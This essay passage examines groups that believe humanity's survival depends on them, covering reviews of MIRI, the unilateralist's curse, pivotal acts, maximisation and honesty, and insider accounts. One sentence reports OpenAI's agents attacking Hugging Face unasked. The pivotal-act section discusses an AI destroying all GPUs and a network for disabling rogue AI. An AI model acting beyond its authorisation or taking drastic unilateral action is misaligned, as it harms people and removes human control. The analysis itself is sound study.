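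MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence of poor work. But a group making no progress could correctly make the same prediction. MIRI would have helped its case more by naming a result that would impress such reviewers and when it expected to have it.

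The selection of papers may also have put MIRI at a disadvantage. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff to find out what MIRI would achieve if it hired more people. A MIRI staff member later complained that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper MIRI sent that was written to appeal to academics. But the review was not entirely independent. Paul Christiano, the adviser most optimistic about MIRI's work, had collaborated with MIRI, and Dewey had once been a research associate there.

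Open Philanthropy gave MIRI 500,000 dollars for a year. It had considered 1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, and thought any amount from nothing up to that could be justified. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date. Open Philanthropy's reasons were mostly not about the papers. It knew that its judgement might be wrong, wanted people in the field to think in different ways, and credited MIRI with describing the problem in detail when very few others paid attention to it. Part of the money was thanks for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

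Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic writing had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and that some were reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. In 2010, multifoliaterose had made much the same complaint, based on a few acquaintances. Open Philanthropy knew the field much better than multifoliaterose did, and it still decided that MIRI deserved support.

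### From 20 per cent to 10

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. As he understood Yudkowsky and Soares, they believed that catastrophe was very likely unless somebody made significant progress on many of the problems in MIRI's theory. They thought there was some chance that another approach would make the theory unnecessary, but didn't know of one.

Dewey shared many of their concerns. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that some mistakes in the design of a powerful AI would be catastrophic. But he couldn't find anyone who had used a complete theory of this kind to design a real AI system or fix a fault in one. He was also struck by how few AI researchers were enthusiastic about it. MIRI's oddness and unfamiliar way of writing might explain some of this, but not all of it, because researchers had taken up other problems that MIRI had proposed,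 such as how to build an AI that lets people correct it.

As a counterexample, he was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though few philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social barriers and poor communication. The same might have been true of MIRI's AI research, but he knew of no comparable group of experts who had studied that research closely and thought highly of it.

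Dewey thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that the theory would significantly help people build safe AI if it matured and they did relatively little other research on AI safety. Taking other research into account, he put the chance at about 10 per cent. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason and decide as people do, using human demonstrations and feedback. If that worked, MIRI's theory would add little.

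The figure that matters to a donor is 10 per cent, because a donor's money can't stop everyone else's research. A one in ten chance of helping greatly with such a serious problem is an excellent reason to fund some of the work. But if Dewey was right, there was about a 90 per cent chance that the theory would not make that much difference.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

Open Philanthropy (2017) then gave MIRI 3.75 million dollars over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It made the grant sooner than it had expected, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher who cared about safety had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, one of the five results from 2016. Its advisers' opinions, taken together, still left it sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but it now had better grounds for thinking there was a "nontrivial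 chance" that the research would prove extremely valuable.

One enthusiastic reviewer is weak evidence that research is good if a funder asks enough people. If ten experts each have a 10 per cent chance of loving a mediocre piece of work, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them will. But excellent work would almost certainly have at least one distinguished admirer, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy hadn't found one. The new review came from such an admirer, which removed a reason for thinking the research worthless. For a project that will probably fail but could be extremely valuable, this can justify a larger grant even if most experts remain unimpressed.

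Open Philanthropy made a third grant to MIRI in February 2019, of $2,652,500 over two years. Its view of the case for and against MIRI was much the same as before (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019).

### How the verdicts have held up

Karnofsky's worst misjudgement in 2012 was about the danger. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI would prove irrelevant, but AI companies now employ many people to give their systems the goals the companies intend. He was partly right that intelligence and helpfulness would turn out to be much the same thing, since companies train their models to be useful, and the models usually do roughly what people ask. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to.

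Muehlhauser was right that people would build agents even if tools were safer. Companies whose AI systems only answered questions soon let them act, because customers wanted work done and not just advice. Karnofsky's idea that AI could help solve the safety problem has lasted better, and some companies now hope to automate much of their safety research.

The reviewers' doubts about MIRI's theory also look sound so far. The most capable systems came from deep learning, where the advisers thought the theory was least likely to help. Companies train these systems partly on human demonstrations and ratings, as Dewey expected. MIRI admitted in 2020 that its main research push had largely failed, but this supports the doubts less directly because the push began after the advisers had read the papers.

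The reviewers may still have been right about MIRI and wrong about what the world needs. If nobody can make superintelligent machines safe without understanding how they reason, as Soares feared, then the theory was necessary and nobody has completed it. MIRI's leaders have moved closer to Karnofsky's first objection. They now think that anyone who built such a machine with present methods would cause a catastrophe, however good their intentions.

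### What to ask a group

These reviews suggest that any group claiming to be necessary needs separate evidence for each premise of its claim, because MIRI did well on some premises and badly on others. A donor could ask for that evidence.

| Premise | Evidence to ask for | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real and near enough | Dated forecasts, and comments from experts who have read the argument closely | The dates pass, or the experts raise a specific objection that the group can't answer |
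| People can avert it | A trial on a small or harmless version of the danger | The method fails the trial, or nobody can think of a trial |
| Only one kind of work averts it | The group's written reply to the best rival approach, and comments on it from people who use that approach | They can solve the problem another way, or have good reasons to think it won't arise |
| Only this group will do that work in time | A list of others who could do it, and a plan for what the group would do if a rival were better placed | Others have started, or the group wouldn't help a better rival |
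| The group can succeed | Dated milestones, and results that unsympathetic experts have judged | The group misses its milestones and carries on as before, or impresses only its friends |
| The group's work does not add to the danger | A named condition for stopping, and an outsider who decides whether the group has met it | Nobody can say what would make the group stop, or the group changes the condition when it applies |

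An unsympathetic expert is most useful for judging whether a result is correct and difficult. Judging whether the result matters is harder, and there the expert's reasons are more useful than the verdict. A group's plan for what it would do if a better-placed rival appeared tests its honesty as well as whether it could be replaced. If the group can't imagine any rival it would help, it probably hasn't looked for one.

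Suppose a charity with 15 biologists claims that humanity will die out in a pandemic unless the charity finishes a machine for detecting new viruses in sewage. Disease experts agree that a terrible pandemic is possible, but few expect one to kill everybody. They also point out that early detection saves lives only if somebody then stops the virus from spreading, and that better masks and cleaner air would help even without early detection.

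The charity had promised that by June its machine would detect eight out of ten harmless viruses that a health agency secretly added to the samples, but it detects five. A government laboratory with a similar machine detects six, and the charity says it will hand over its designs if the laboratory is still ahead in a year. The charity has also agreed to stop publishing its results if the health agency decides they would help someone design a virus that the machines can't detect.

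The charity has shown that it is honest and fairly competent, but the laboratory's work shows that the charity isn't necessary. A donor could reasonably fund another year's work, then support whichever machine does better in the next trial.

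## How should a group act if it believes the claim?

A group that has answered every reviewer's objections and reasonably concluded that humanity's survival depends on its work still has to decide what this belief entitles it to do. Almost any step can seem justified if the alternative is extinction, but other groups with the same belief will reason the same way. In the earlier example, 51 groups out of 1,000 claimed to be decisive and 50 of them were wrong. If each of those 50 took a drastic step with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40 per cent. Telling only the mistaken groups to hold back wouldn't help, because none of them knows that it is mistaken.

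The belief can also make a harmful action look like a good one. Suppose a group thinks that catastrophe is 90 per cent likely unless it intervenes, and 30 per cent likely if it does. If the second estimate is right but the risk without intervention is really 10 per cent, the group will triple the risk while believing that it has cut it by two-thirds.

### The most optimistic group decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that groups can do harm in this way even if all of them are unselfish and none is biased towards optimism. In one of their examples, 20 countries can each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, changing everyone's climate.

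The unilateralist's curse is that a harmful step becomes more likely as more groups are able to take it on their own. If N groups could each take the step, and each independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A single group with a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the step is fairly safe, but with 20 such groups the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent.

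The unilateralist's curse resembles a problem at auctions. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. As with the optimizer's curse, the highest estimate tends to be too high, and more so when more people make estimates. When anyone in a group can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether someone acts.

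In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The case of Joseph Rotblat, who later left the Manhattan Project, is harder to judge. He realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might make a bomb possible, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he changed his mind and told colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started Britain's bomb project. Other physicists had made similar discoveries, so the secret would have lasted only if they had all kept it.

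A group that thinks it is necessary is especially likely to be the one that acts, because it places an enormous value on its own success. The groups able to act may also be unusually optimistic, because people who think a technology is too dangerous to use tend not to develop it. A vote among those who have the technology therefore leaves out many people who would have voted against using it.

The same problem arises when any one group can block something good. Suppose a pause in AI development would be wise, but would collapse if any one of five AI companies refused to join. If each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the pause has a 41 per cent chance of failing.

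### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They call this the principle of conformity and suggest three ways to follow it.

The simplest approach is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. This may settle the matter, but people often still disagree after a full discussion. Some groups don't know who else could act, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share.

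Another way is for each group to correct its own estimate. Its decision only matters if every other group has decided not to act, so it should judge the step as if it knew they had all decided against it. Sensible bidders at an auction lower their bids for the same reason. In a model where possible steps are worth zero on average, and both their true values and the errors in judging them have a standard deviation of 1, a lone group should act on any estimate above zero. With two groups, the threshold for each rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people who make this correction largely escape the curse. But they need to know roughly how many others could act and how they think, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage such calculations.

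Lastly, a group can keep its opinion but let others decide whether it acts on it. It might follow existing laws, hold a vote among everyone able to act, or try to imagine how such a vote would go. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias, since tall people are no more optimistic than short ones. A better method is for the people involved to agree on a policy, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended research that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed it after a conference at Asilomar in California produced safety guidelines in 1975.

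In the example with 20 groups, requiring a group to get approval from at least one other group before acting would cut the chance of the harmful step from 64 per cent to 26 per cent. Requiring approval from two others would cut it to about 8 per cent. These rules would help much less if all the groups had read the same mistaken paper.

### When deferring is the mistake

The same rule also prevents good steps that few people recognise as good. If each of 20 groups has only a 10 per cent chance of seeing the merit of an unusual idea, and each is free to act alone, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will act on it. If two others must approve, the chance falls to 32 per cent, and if a majority must approve, it is less than one in a million.

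Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of the other people who had access presumably thought that nobody should leak them, so the principle of conformity implies that he should have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it isn't clear whether the principle would have done more good than harm in the past, because dissidents started much of what we now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, relies on this admission to argue that acting alone has usually been for the best.

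Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. Past societies also suppressed dissent heavily, so the curse may have brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level. They suspect this is less true of science today, where people win prizes for being original and first.

History is also a poor guide to steps that could cause an existential catastrophe. If an independent action killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so we can only study the ones humanity survived. The case for deferring is therefore strongest when a step is irreversible and affects people who haven't agreed to it, and weak when a group only wants to study an unpopular idea, which it can safely do without anyone's permission.

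### Planning a single decisive act

Some people who worry about AI think that one developer may have to carry out a pivotal act, a single step large enough to remove the danger. Critics suspect Anthropic of planning one. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He argues that nothing much weaker would work, because an AI able to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one must be powerful enough to be dangerous too.

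Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees that humanity may need to change course drastically, but thinks it very unwise for one institution to plan to bring this about alone. If a company intended to destroy everyone else's chips, its rivals would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and would hurry to act first. The company would also have to recruit people willing to violate other companies' property rights and other countries' borders. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might someday use an AI against the company to serve a different idea of the greater good.

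Critch would rather see many companies and governments each make part of the change. For example, he imagines a far more secure internet, with a network of devices that can disable any equipment running a rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but what he calls a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts of it. He accepts that a pivotal process would take much more coordination and might never happen, but expects it to frighten people less, partly because it wouldn't change the whole world at once.

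Yudkowsky replied by asking who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had talked of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such a step would be, and he thought Critch's plan sounded milder only because it was vaguer. Other readers doubted the network would work. One argued that any system able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated, so an AI much cleverer than people could probably hack it. Another wondered what would happen if the network were in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia.

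These replies weaken Critch's example more than his argument, because none of them shows that a company could plan a pivotal act without alarming its rivals. But if nobody can find a joint plan that would work, he has shown only that acting alone is dangerous, not that there is a safer way. The international halt that Yudkowsky now favours is fairly close to a pivotal process.

### When only one goal counts

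A group can do harm just by treating its goal as the only thing that matters, even if it plans nothing as dramatic as a pivotal act. Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, made this criticism of effective altruism, a movement he belonged to and helped to fund. Maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which he considers a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, but they can't measure good reliably and disagree about what it is. For example, they disagree about whether it would be better or worse for the future to contain more people.

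Believing a necessity claim makes a group much more tempted to lie. If telling a donor a small lie would raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a million, the lie would save 8,000 of today's 8 billion people in expectation. A group that counted only lives would tell it. But if the donor found out, the lie could just as easily lower the chance by as much. Nobody can measure such small changes in either direction, so the group could use the calculation to excuse a lie without knowing whether the lie would help.

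Karnofsky thinks that honesty probably does serve most of the goals effective altruists have, which suggests that people who maximised correctly would stay honest. But he doubts that this argument is compelling enough to persuade nearly everyone. If even a fifth of effective altruists concluded that they should lie and break promises when it seemed useful, the movement would be unusually untrustworthy, and the rest would have less reason to behave well. He thought that effective altruists mostly avoided this because they were reasonable people with a mixture of values, not because of their theory.

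A reader objected that effective altruists are mostly pushed towards moderation, because they want other people to like them, grew up with ordinary morality and don't want to embarrass the movement. This is probably true of most members, but a few who don't feel these pressures can do a lot of damage. About two months after the essay appeared, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, later went to prison for fraud. One fraud isn't enough evidence to blame the movement's ideas, but Karnofsky said that if he rewrote the essay, he would make the part about avoiding these dangers less reassuring.

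### Two accounts from inside

In 2021 two former researchers described working for groups whose members thought the future of the world might depend on them. Other people dispute important parts of both accounts.

Zoe Curzi worked at Leverage Research, an organisation in Oakland, California, that the philosopher Geoff Anders founded in 2011. Its staff tried psychological techniques on themselves and one another, hoping to become capable of solving the world's largest problems. Curzi wrote that Leverage had a plan to save the world, and that a supervisor told her there was good reason to think Anders was the best philosopher who had ever lived. She described months of almost constant terror that colleagues were invading her mind, and nights spent praying to rid herself of "demons" she felt she had picked up from them.

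For *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, Laurenson interviewed Anders and many of his former staff. She discloses that she has close friends among them. Curzi's former colleagues expressed support for her, but many thought she had described other people inaccurately, and a member of her own working group said that much of the detail was "diametrically opposed" to what had happened. Curzi believed that at least one person had had a breakdown, which Laurenson takes to mean a psychotic one, but Laurenson found little evidence of this. Some former members still value the techniques. One says they greatly relieved headaches she had had since she was seven.

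Other members had worried about the techniques at the time. Emily Crotteau told Laurenson that in July 2018 she called a meeting about the side effects of "bodywork", a therapy that involves touch. When her colleagues described panic attacks and paralysis, she recommended slowing down. According to Crotteau, Anders then rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. Anders says he thought she and her friends were trying to monopolise the technique. Several former members said they cared about one another and wanted Leverage to survive, so they had done things they believed to be psychologically dangerous.

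Anders broke up most of the organisation in 2019. An internal inquiry, which he published in 2022, attributed many of the bad experiences to the difficulty of psychological self-improvement and of a complex, emotionally intense project. Several former members, including Crotteau, were bitterly disappointed by the inquiry.

The other account, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), concerns MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled several people saying that there would have been no real chance of saving the world without Yudkowsky. She wrote that when MIRI's leaders came to expect powerful AI sooner, they became very secretive and told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when such AI would arrive, saying that discussing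 it could bring the danger closer.

She increasingly felt that it was "uniquely my job" to make AI safe. In October 2017, after taking psychedelic drugs, she had a psychotic episode in which she believed that she had destroyed much of the world. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She did not find the belief surprising after more than a year among people who encouraged her to consider that a blog post might destroy the world.

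Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, disagreed about the cause. He blamed a circle of MIRI's critics to which Taylor had belonged, saying it encouraged psychedelic drug use and paranoia about MIRI, though he didn't have hard evidence for everything he alleged. He thought MIRI had been right to be concerned about her. Taylor responded to this criticism in *Occupational Infohazards*, and reported that Yudkowsky and others had called her first account misleading because it left out the circle's influence. Someone who had worked at the Center for Applied Rationality said their friendships outside the community had grown stronger during that time, whereas Taylor described growing distant from old friends and family. Another person, who had worked at both organisations and hadn't much enjoyed either, was confident that Leverage had done more widespread harm.

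We can't tell from these accounts how much of the distress came from believing that the world depended on the group. Drugs, untested therapies and friendships that overlapped with work may have contributed, and nobody has compared these groups with similar ones with humbler aims. Taylor said that ordinary companies often damage their employees' mental health, and she didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

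Taylor doesn't object to every group that thinks it is special, since small groups such as the early quantum physicists have sometimes had a large effect on history. But she warns that the belief can cut a group off from other people's ideas, concentrate attention on a few leaders, and press members to attempt, or pretend to attempt, more than they can do. In both accounts, someone who raised a concern or wanted to talk openly met resistance from colleagues who feared that doing so would hold back important work or add to the danger. A group that reacts this way loses the people most likely to point out its mistakes.

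### Rules for a group that believes it

The group should publish its argument so that people with no stake in it can look for mistakes. Publishing may also attract people who can help, though they might make the group less necessary. The risk is that some details could help others cause the catastrophe or build something dangerous sooner. A group can usually explain why it thinks the world needs its work without revealing how to do the dangerous parts. If it keeps its reasons secret too, outsiders can't tell whether it has any.

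The group should also pay people who expect the argument to fail to review it, and publish their reports unedited. It could ask them to start by checking each premise as a donor would. This takes time from the group's best researchers, and the reviewers may be wrong, as Karnofsky was about the danger from AI in 2012. The group therefore needn't obey them, but it should answer their objections in public before taking a step it can't undo.

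Keeping to ordinary moral limits, such as not lying, stealing or threatening people, protects everyone else if the group is mistaken. It also makes other people more willing to cooperate with the group if it is right. Keeping to these limits could be disastrous in the rare case where only a crime would save humanity. But many more groups will think they are in that position than are, so an exception for such cases would mostly be used by groups that are mistaken. The group should write its limits down early, before it has a deadline and a reason to weaken them.

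Some work must stay secret, but a group shouldn't be the only judge of its own secrets. It could give a few outsiders access to everything, the right to talk privately to any member of staff, and permission to warn the public if they find something seriously wrong. Each extra person may leak the secret or delay an urgent decision. Outsiders the group chooses may also be its friends, so it would be better if another body appointed them. Staff also need to be able to leave without losing their homes or their right to stay in the country. According to Laurenson, this could be difficult at Leverage.

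Finally, the group should help a better placed project, as OpenAI once promised to do. If its aim is for humanity to survive, it shouldn't matter which group succeeds, but in practice the people involved care a great deal. *Managing risks while trying to do good* observes that nearly everyone wants status, including altruists, and that they often receive it for trying, before anyone has seen the results. Leaders admired for trying to save the world will find it hard to hand over the work, so they should agree in advance on the conditions for doing so and let an outsider decide when a rival has met them.

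Stepping aside also has a drawback, because the world loses a backup. In the earlier example of two rival rockets, the chance of disaster was 1 per cent. If one team closes down and helps the other make its rocket 95 per cent reliable, the chance rises to 5 per cent. A group should therefore stop competing if the race is making everyone careless, or if the rival can do much more with its help, but not merely because the rival is ahead.
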